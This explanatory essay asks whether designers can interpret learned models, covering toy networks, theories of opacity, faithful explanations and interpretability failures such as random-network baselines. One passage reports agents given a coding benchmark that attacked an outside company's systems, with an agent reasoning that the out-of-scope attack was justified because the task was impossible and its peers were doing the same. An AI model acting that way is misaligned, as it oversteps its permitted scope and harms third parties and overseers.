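# Whether learned systems can be interpreted even by their designers

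## What the makers of a learned model know about it

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by a training procedure, not on rules that a person wrote. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are learned models, and so are most programs that recognise faces or translate text. Their makers can print out every one of those numbers but often cannot say why a model gave one answer rather than another, and researchers disagree about whether they will ever be able to. This matters to lenders, for instance, because some laws require them to explain mortgage decisions, and to companies that would like to know what a model will get wrong before they release it.

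Designers of ordinary software can usually explain why it does what it does. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that nobody programmed the particular choices a language model makes.

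### A network small enough to work by hand

Most learned models today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic carried out by units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule replaces any negative total with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons further along. The weights, including the constants, stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

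Take a staircase lamp with two switches. Write 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. The lamp should light when exactly one switch is up, so the output should be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, two neurons in the middle and one output can do the job:

- first neuron = *a* + *b*, or zero if that is negative
- second neuron = *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative
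- output = first neuron − 2 × second neuron

With both switches up, the first neuron comes to 2 and the second to 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0 and the lamp stays dark. With one switch up, the neurons come to 1 and 0, and the output is 1. With both down, both neurons and the output are 0.

Anyone can repeat these steps with a pencil, but the rule "exactly one" does not appear in any of the network's nine numbers (six weights and three constants, two of which are zero). A reader can work out that the −2 cancels the sum when both switches are up, but this is an interpretation that requires looking at all the numbers together. In another network, a weight of −2 could serve a different purpose.

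A second network does the same job with different weights:

- first neuron = *a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative
- second neuron = *b* − *a*, or zero if that is negative
- output = first neuron + second neuron

| Switches (*a*, *b*) | Output wanted | Network using the sum | Network using the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
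| 0.5, 0.5 | nobody said | 1 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every switch position the designer thought of, but if both switches stick halfway, one network lights the lamp and the other doesn't.

### How training sets the weights

Training sets the model's weights, including the −2, so nobody has to choose them. The weights start at arbitrary values, and the designer supplies examples together with the desired outputs. For each example, the procedure measures how far the model's output is from the target and works out whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next example.

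Suppose training has reached the first lamp network, except that the last weight is −1.5 instead of −2. With both switches up, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0, so the squared error is 0.25. By calculus, the slope of that error for each output weight is twice the difference between the actual and correct outputs, times the activation that the weight multiplies. That gives 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 for the first weight and 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the second. One training step here subtracts a tenth of each slope from its weight, turning 1 into 0.8 and −1.5 into −1.6. (Real training would change the other weights as well.) The output with both switches up is now 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, but with only one up it has dropped from the correct 1 to 0.8. The total squared error over the four switch positions has fallen from 0.25 to 0.08. Further steps, taken over all four positions, bring the two weights towards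 1 and −2.

The training procedure measures only error on the examples. It doesn't record what each weight is for. A network that uses the sum and one that uses the difference both have zero error, so the procedure doesn't distinguish between them, and different starting values can lead to either.

A language model is produced by the same kind of arithmetic. Software turns text into numbers, the network computes a score for every possible next fragment of text, and training raises the score of the fragment that actually came next. Later training adjusts the same weights to favor answers that people prefer or automatic checks score highly. The relevant difference is that a language model has billions of weights instead of nine.

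### What designers know, and what they do not

The designers know the architecture, meaning how many neurons there are and how they connect. They also know the training data, at least in bulk, and the objective, which is the error that training reduces. They can read every weight, and every activation for any input they run. Amodei compares them to a gardener who chooses the species, the water and the trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

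The makers of a learned model do not know what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried, largely because they do not know which rule its weights carry out. Someone who knows that a lamp network uses the sum can predict what it will do with two half-raised switches. Without the rule, they would have to run the network to find out. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. A message of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10<sup>47</sup> forms.

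Designers do predict some things well. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that models improve overall along regular trends, but that specific abilities, such as when a model begins to do arithmetic, are very hard to foresee. Amodei compared this to the weather, which is predictable on average but not on a given day. When asked what changes inside a model when it becomes able to add, Amodei said nobody knew yet.

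Reading a model's activations is not enough to interpret it either. Anthropic describes a model's internal state as a long list of numbers without a clear meaning, because each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Each component of an ordinary program has a clear purpose, but Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* compares a language model's neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they combine. Nick Cammarata now questions this picture in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that most neurons are readable.

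### Access and defects

People use the phrase "black box" to mean either that nobody can look inside a system or that nobody has finished making sense of what is there. James Henry (2026), a blogger and not a full-time researcher, describes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* a university event at which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups fully understand modern AI. The official answer was that nobody does, because AIs are black boxes. Henry agreed that nobody fully understands them but objected to the reason. Only people who send text to a model over the internet and get text back are unable to look inside it.

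Someone with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and see outputs, while someone with white-box access can also read and alter its weights and activations. The public has black-box access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's engineers can have white-box access. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can also have white-box access to that model. So when a model's makers fail to explain it, the cause is not lack of access. Henry compares the problem to understanding *C. elegans*, a small worm. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does and why.

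In the lamp example, a tester who can only flip the switches to their four normal positions will never tell the two networks apart, but one with white-box access can read the weights and do it in a minute. Researchers disagree about how much of that advantage remains when a network has billions of weights.

A defect here means a behaviour, or a disposition to it, that the makers would reject if they knew of it. The definition includes dispositions because a fault can be present in the weights before anything triggers it. If the lamp's makers want it dark when both switches stick halfway, the network that uses the sum is defective even if no switch ever sticks. The standard is the makers' own, so a behaviour that they intended and users hate may be wrong, but it is not a defect.

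A case from July 2026 shows how serious a defect in a learned model can be. OpenAI had given a coding benchmark to a group of AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that the agents instead attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but justified continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training in response, which suggests that it rejected the behaviour.

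### What developers admit

In the best-known statement of the makers' ignorance, a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words, or why it made a mistake in a task it usually gets right.

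The admission concerns precise understanding, and the essay reports a good deal of partial understanding. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, in a mid-sized commercial model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so on those figures the researchers had catalogued three per cent at most. He also had reasons to dwell on how little anyone knew, because he was calling for more spending on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), inviting applications to Anthropic's own team, and defending export controls on chips as a way to gain time. But he was optimistic about the remedy. He bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

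That date is now close, and developers have not announced that they understand their models. In September 2026 VandeHei and Allen reported that every leading laboratory had a team assigned to work out what its own AI was doing. The laboratories still mostly tested a model by giving it a task and watching. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, wrote that month that checking whether models hold to their makers' aims was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps ones that look inside the models. The remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" is weaker evidence, because it concerns the technology's consequences rather than its workings.

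Amodei's emphasis has moved from the present gap to how fast it might grow. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI that helps build its successors could outrun "our ability to understand and control these systems". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of losing control depends in part on how well developers can see what a model is doing inside.

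Researchers in the field are, if anything, blunter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower problems on which it could measure progress. In October 2026 Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Understanding has no agreed unit, so the figure is better read as a judgement than as a measurement. All of this testimony is good evidence that nobody yet fully understands the largest models, but it leaves open whether anybody could.

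### Three claims

From this state of affairs many people draw a stronger conclusion, which consists of three claims:

1. The designers of a complex learned model cannot explain it.
2. The gap between what a model does and what its designers can explain widens as models get larger.
3. Defects therefore show only when somebody measures outcomes, that is, what the model does in use.

Amodei's essay contains a milder version of each. He writes that developers *do not* understand their models, but they could still learn to. He calls bigger models "more complicated still", but they would not be harder to explain if the tools improved faster than the models grew. On defects, he writes that jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model past its safeguards, can only be found by trial, but adds that people who could look inside a model might be able to block all of them systematically.

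The third claim follows from the other two only if finding a defect requires an explanation of the whole model, and a partial explanation might be enough to expose a particular fault. Amodei argues that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. If he is right, measured outcomes may also fail to reveal some defects.

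## Kinds of opacity and degrees of understanding

The first claim, that designers cannot explain a complex learned model, leaves open what stops them and what they would need to know to explain it. A system is opaque to anyone who cannot understand its workings, whatever the reason. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant, the branch manager and the engineer who trained the software may all find it opaque, but for different reasons.

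### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or state may keep the workings secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to follow them, or the difficulty may lie in the character and scale of machine learning itself. Burrell traces this last difficulty to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason, in a passage quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Ordinary training does not favour weights that a person could put into words.

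Secrecy can keep designers from understanding a system when it includes a part they bought. A company that builds a product on another firm's language model, for example, may have only black-box access to that model. Designers may also lack the training to understand a whole system, because large systems combine several specialisms. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) discusses simulations run by experts from several fields, where knowing one field is not enough to understand the whole. Better documentation and more colleagues would fix both problems. The claim that designers cannot explain their models therefore rests on the difficulty that remains when a skilled engineer has every file and weight.

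### Knowing every step

The definition of opacity that philosophers cite most often comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), which is about scientific simulations, not learned models. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time *t* if and only if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at *t*. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

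Ordinary opacity therefore depends on the person and the date. The first lamp network is opaque to someone who has just received its nine numbers, until they work out what the −2 does. Essential opacity depends on what kind of being X is, so a process could be essentially opaque to humans but not to some other reasoner. In practice, judgements of essential opacity also depend on the date, because people can only judge what is impossible with the tools of their time. Humphreys accepts that new mathematics could one day make an opaque simulation transparent.

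*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) disputes this focus on the observer, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) treats most opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the cost of checking how it was produced. On this view, a bank that cannot explain a refusal may have decided not to pay for the explanation.

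Beisbart instead objects that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant. If a whole simulated year counts as one element, a scientist can learn all the elements from the output. If each addition counts as one, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to.

### The rule, the code and the run

Creel avoids some of this trouble by asking what a person wants to know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Run transparency matters for a telescope carried by a balloon, for example, because cosmic rays can flip bits in its electronics and corrupt the data, and reading the code would not reveal this.

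A person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Engineers can follow an image through a small neural network neuron by neuron, and they know the training procedure, but Creel points out that they still don't know how the network's learned rule produces the right label, so they lack functional transparency. They are like someone in the lamp example who can do all the sums but hasn't noticed that they amount to "exactly one switch is up".

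Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) draws different distinctions, specifically for learned models. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it at once, which in practice means working through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, can have this last property, but deep networks, which have many layers of neurons, lack it.

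### Five hard cases

Suppose a lender asks applicants twenty yes-or-no questions. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, so the lender could list a decision for each set in a table and look applicants up. It could instead use a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question and the twentieth answer leads to a decision. Another lender might use a linear model whose inputs are 10,000 numbers about each applicant.

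Two more cases involve no learning. One is a program that many engineers have extended over decades. The other is a proof that only a computer has checked in full. An example is Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof required a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations.

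| Case | Can one person know every step? (Humphreys) | Does anyone know the general rule? (Creel) | Can one person understand the code? (Creel) | Can a person work out one output by hand? (Lipton) | Does each part have a plain meaning? (Lipton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | After 12 days' reading | Only "find the row" | Yes | Yes, in one step | Yes |
| Decision tree | After 12 days' reading | Only "follow the branch" | Yes | Yes, in 20 steps | Yes |
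| Huge codebase | No | In outline | No | No | Mostly |
| Long computer proof | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear model | After 28 hours' arithmetic | Yes, a weighted sum | Yes | After 28 hours | Only if the inputs do |

The times assume one second to read a row or a question and ten seconds to multiply and add, with no breaks. At that speed, a person would need about 3,200 years to work through a language model with ten billion weights, each used once, for a single fragment of text.

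The lookup table does well on most of these tests but explains nothing. Anyone can find the right row and read "refuse", but the row contains no reason. The lender might have filled in the table by running a neural network on every set of answers. The table would then give the same output as the network for every possible input and be just as puzzling. So a complete record of what a model does is not enough to explain it.

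The decision tree reveals a little more, because the twenty answers on an applicant's branch show which facts led to the decision. But they don't show whether the lender generally treats self-employed people worse. To find that out, someone has to compare the 524,288 endings for self-employed applicants with the 524,288 for everyone else, or write a program to do it. Lipton concludes that deep trees and linear models with very many inputs, which people often call inherently interpretable, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

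The linear model is tedious to work through, but the effect of changing one input is easy to predict. If that input rises by 1 and the rest stay the same, the total changes by exactly the input's weight. But people can read too much into the weight. In Lipton's example of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

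Old codebases are opaque simply because people keep adding to them. Creel describes climate models full of "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. The resulting errors can go unnoticed for years. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard cosmology packages, the comparison exposed coding errors that their field had not known about. Such a program may be opaque to each engineer even though the team together can account for most of it. Unlike a neural network's weights, each part was also written by a person, usually for some purpose.

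The computer proof is opaque because its run is too long for anyone to check by hand, although mathematicians know the method and can read the program. Reading faster would make the proof less opaque, but not the neural network, because engineers can record the network's whole run and still not know its method.

### From knowledge to understanding

Even someone with unlimited reading speed might not understand a computation. Beisbart imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked each one. She knows that one variable rose above 1 at a certain step, and that just before this it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. But she may not see that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

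Susan lacks understanding, which Beisbart, following the philosopher Alison Hills, treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an outcome occurred can explain it in their own words and infer how it would differ if the circumstances were slightly different. The second ability is very demanding. For example, the British climate model HadCM3 predicted that the sea would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Its users know the starting conditions and the equations, and they can test whether the program solves the equations properly. But they find it extremely difficult to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

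The climate scientists still have an advantage over the makers of a language model. They wrote equations that describe air and oceans, so they can explain a result in those terms without going through the billions of additions the computer performed. Nobody wrote a similar higher-level description of what a language model computes. If one exists, researchers have to recover it from the model's weights and activations.

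Beisbart defines opacity as how difficult people find it to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. San Pedro also argues, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees. A graded definition suits learned models better than a yes-or-no one, because someone who has found out how a language model adds two numbers, but not how it writes a poem, has made the model less opaque.

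### The trained model and its training

Deep networks can be opaque in two separate ways. People may be unable to say why the trained network turns a given input into a given output, which is opacity of inference. They may also be unable to say how the training data led to these particular weights, which is opacity of training. A doctor can likewise explain a diagnosis by describing the case in hand ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or the experience behind the judgement ("earlier patients with these symptoms had cancer").

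The argument for distinguishing kinds of opacity is that they have different causes. To find the causes, one can start with a model that people already find readable, such as a small decision tree, and add one suspect property at a time. Kinks in the arithmetic don't make the model unreadable, since people can follow income tax, which has a kink at the edge of every band. Quantities that combine several inputs don't either, because people are used to them (mass is volume times density). Size does make it unreadable, because a reader can't follow a tree with a million questions even though each question is plain.

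Some very large models are simple enough that anyone can recompute a given number in them directly from the data, so size alone doesn't obscure training. Training becomes obscure when it proceeds in small steps whose result depends on the order of the examples, as in neural networks. This is true even of the lamp network. A reader can work out its rule from the weights, but not which starting values and examples led to the sum rather than the difference.

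A developer could keep a full record of the training, but it would be too long for a person to read. For a model with a billion weights trained on a million batches of examples, the record would contain up to 10<sup>15</sup> separate changes.

This argument shows that size alone is enough to make a model hard to read. It is weaker evidence that nothing else matters, because properties that are harmless separately may make a model harder to read when combined. A million neurons that each take part in many concepts could be much harder to read than a million simple questions. If so, the number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a model will be to explain.

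In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif reports that the philosopher Florian Boge draws a related distinction between lacking insight into how a model operates and lacking insight into what it represents. An engineer could know which inputs raise a neuron's activation, and by how much, without knowing whether the neuron stands for income, age or nothing that has a name. Greif notes that learning more about a model's inner workings may not be enough to show what it represents.

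### Are people any easier to explain?

Judges, doctors and loan officers are also opaque, yet society lets them make decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of AI overestimate how transparent people are and so hold machines to a double standard. The reasons people give for a decision need not match the process that produced it. A loan officer may rely on a first impression, and a judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent. Research on prejudicial publicity suggests that it affects judges and jurors similarly, despite the judges' training.

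Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. That Mary is saving for a house is a good explanation of why she stays in on Saturday, and a better one than a list of her brain states. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to provide explanations at a similar level. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer that they would have got the cheapest rate if they had kept night driving to 10% of the total. A House of Lords committee proposed letting regulators insist on more transparent AI in fields such as law and medicine, even if that made it somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object because the people who now decide such cases couldn't meet that standard themselves.

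Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. Hill argues that the hidden processes in human minds are fairly stable and similar from person to person, and that people have learned from long experience what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly and come from different data and goals, so their hidden processes may produce kinds of error or discrimination that no human would. This is a strong reply because it explains how people can tolerate opacity in a colleague and worry about it in a machine without being inconsistent.

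Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some failures need an explanation in terms of design. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max whose crash killed 189 people, an automatic system pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing leaves out the fact an engineer would need, which is that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can change an algorithm far more easily than a brain, and so bear more responsibility for how it works. Their example is better evidence that design explanations are needed than that they are available for learned models, since engineers had specified the Boeing system and could trace the fault. The makers of a learned model may have no such specification.

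United Nations University's *Rational opacity* offers another reply. It accepts that human institutions have always been opaque, but points out that people can question, appeal and sometimes overturn a human judgement, which is much harder when a system makes millions of decisions a day. In an earlier, partial answer to this objection, Zerilli and colleagues noted that courts often restrict appeals and that a supreme court's ruling also binds millions. They would therefore set the standard by what is at stake, not by who or what decides.

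They do allow that a stricter standard would probably be justified for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people. The Psychologist reports that a research team reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that demanding more transparency from the more accurate party might harm society. The Psychologist adds the sensible condition that someone must first show that the algorithm is more accurate.

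Asking a model for its reasons doesn't reliably reveal how it works either. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that a running copy of Claude Opus 4.8 has no insight into its own internal workings. Like a person's, its account of itself may be plausible but wrong, and only separate tests can show whether that account matches what the model computes.

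The comparison with people is relevant to whether a bank or a court may use an opaque system, but it has little bearing on whether the designers can explain that system. Even if human minds were more obscure than neural networks, the engineers would still not know what their model will do with an input nobody has tried. They do have one advantage over psychologists, because they can record every activation and rerun the same case with a single number changed.

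### To whom, about what, and for which purpose

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) treat opacity as relative to what a person knows and wants, and they distinguish explaining one output from explaining how the whole system works. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the image would correctly point to the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label affected CLIP's answer more than the fruit did. The researchers then looked inside the model and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so they could expect the same mistake with other objects and labels.

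The question "Can the designers explain it?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is explaining, what access, skill and time they have, which part of the model's behaviour they must account for, and for what purpose. A borrower who was refused a loan may need to know only which change would have led to approval. An engineer repairing a fault needs to know its cause inside the model, and the explanation must hold for similar cases. A company that wants to rule out defects before release needs an account that covers inputs nobody has tried. The impossibility arguments address whether a readable account could ever cover all of them. Designers can already give the borrower's kind of explanation for many models, so the claim that they cannot explain what they build must be about the explanations that the engineer or the company needs.

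## When an explanation is true of the model

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computes. An explanation can be simple, convincing and suited to the engineer's purpose without being faithful. People tend to judge explanations by whether they make sense, which is a poor test because false explanations often make sense too.

### Faithful, plausible, complete and useful

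*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's. Researchers can check the steps by comparing the intermediate values the explanation predicts with the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. The word "faithful" on its own is best kept for explanatory faithfulness, because an engineer needs to know the steps to repair a fault.

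The lamp network that uses the sum shows the difference. Here are three explanations of it:

| Explanation | Right for the four normal switch positions? | Same steps as the network? | Right when both switches stick halfway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It checks whether exactly one switch is up | Yes | Mentions no steps | No prediction |
| It takes the difference between the switches | Yes | No | No |
| It adds the switches and subtracts twice any excess over 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

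All three explanations are plausible, meaning that a reader would find them convincing, but only the last is faithful. It is also complete, because it covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Faithfulness and completeness don't always occur together. An account of how a chatbot adds two-digit numbers could be perfectly faithful and cover only a tiny part of what the chatbot does, while a lookup table copied from a neural network is complete but not faithful.

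Whether an explanation is useful is a separate question from whether it is true of the model. The "difference" explanation is false, but it works well enough for a householder whose switches never stick. An explanation can also match a model closely and still be useless for some purposes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to imitate the network's outputs. The imitation accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs but only 67% of the variation in the real costs, compared with 87% for the network itself and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. Someone who wanted to understand insurance costs would therefore have done better with the directly fitted linear model, though the imitation would still be the better choice for understanding how the network behaves.

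### Convincing pictures of broken networks

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. If the network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps on trained image classifiers. They replaced the classifiers' weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and redrew the maps at each stage.

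Randomising a network's weights erases what it has learned about birds, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Some maps did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when researchers randomised the upper layers. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. People had found the maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to say "bird". The test can expose a bad method, but a method that passes it may still highlight the wrong things.

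A year earlier, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had tried another kind of check, applying the methods of brain research to a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. They removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some removals stopped Donkey Kong from starting but left the other games working.

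A neuroscientist who called these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, because no part of the chip is specific to that game. Each transistor contributes to some basic operation, and a game fails if it needs that operation. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although that was not their function either. These effects were real and repeatable, but they didn't explain how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out. The study is a warning for research on neural networks, where people also remove parts and see what breaks. However, three games are a narrow set of behaviours, and a broader set might have ruled out some of the false explanations.

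### Features in networks that never learned

Newer methods can fail the randomisation test too. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. There may be tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually get a language model to describe them and an automatic test to score the descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the scores would fall if the network had never learned anything. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models.)

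Researchers trained autoencoders on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies of those models with random weights. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature after seeing text that activated it, then had to use the description to distinguish passages with the right words highlighted from passages with the wrong words highlighted.

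For the largest of these models, the descriptions scored about as well on the random copies as on the original. The scores do measure something, since they fell to around chance in a control that gave every word fragment new random numbers each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which is awkward because large models most need explaining.

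In the random networks, a typical feature responded to one or a handful of word fragments, while the trained model's features became less tied to particular fragments in the later layers. "Responds to the word *Tuesday*" may be a true description of a feature in a random network, because the network passes along some information about the word from the text, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned to do.

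Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are worthless. They mention an earlier experiment on chess games in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case, because any given word is rare and so easy to pick out as a feature. They recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

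### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the scan that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false positives.

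*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain none. The paper lists examples for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and several other methods. The neuroscientists could have removed their false discoveries with a standard correction for multiple tests. That correction is often not enough for neural networks, because a random network doesn't produce pure noise. It preserves a lot of information about its input, which a method designed to detect information will find.

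One experiment in the paper trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a film review's sentiment (positive or negative) from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than those on the copies at any layer, although the results for the later layers leaned that way.

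The test behind this result is simple. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is the number of them that score at least as well as the trained one, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. If 9 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 10/101, or about 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none do, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

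A trained model can pass a comparison with random layers. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The model's initial representations of the names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the initial 45%, and by the end they clearly beat the random ones. So the model had learned something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest, because much of the information was already in the initial representations.

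### Two circuits for one behaviour

Even when an explanation beats every random network, other explanations may fit just as well. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the evidence can't single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with two neurons, Left and Right, and an input of 0 or 1. Each neuron copies the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so the output always equals the input.

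A circuit is the set of connected parts that produces a behaviour. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the behaviour remains. The output still equals the input when only Left or only Right is working, so one researcher could report that the circuit runs through Left, another that it runs through Right, and both circuits would pass the test. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, since each has one neuron and the two are interchangeable.

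Forcing a neuron to take a value it wouldn't normally have does settle it:

| Input | Forced change | Network's output | Left-only circuit predicts | Right-only circuit predicts | Circuit with both predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Left set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Right set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These researchers have white-box access, unlike the tester who could only flip the lamp's switches, but their test still can't distinguish between the two explanations. In a network this small, they could find both routes by reading the weights. In a large one, backup routes may operate only for some inputs, so nobody knows in advance which change will reveal them. Researchers sometimes remove a part that seems important, but the behaviour stays the same because other parts compensate, which they call the hydra effect. Exhaustive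 searches of toy networks have found many incompatible circuits that all pass the usual tests.

A network may still have a single underlying explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, and that this explanation consists of the computations the network performs on the things it has learned to represent. Even if they are right, researchers could lack the evidence to identify it.

The remedy in the salmon paper is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will score its errors. The score of an explanation *e* is then its average error:

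*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of the distance between the model's answer to *q* and *e*'s answer to *q*

The best explanation is the one with the lowest *L*. In the example, if the only question is what the network does with ordinary inputs, then Left, Right and the pair all have *L* = 0. Adding questions about forced changes leaves only the pair at *L* = 0. Extra questions can only remove explanations from the list of perfect ones. If there is still a tie, the researchers should report every tied explanation.

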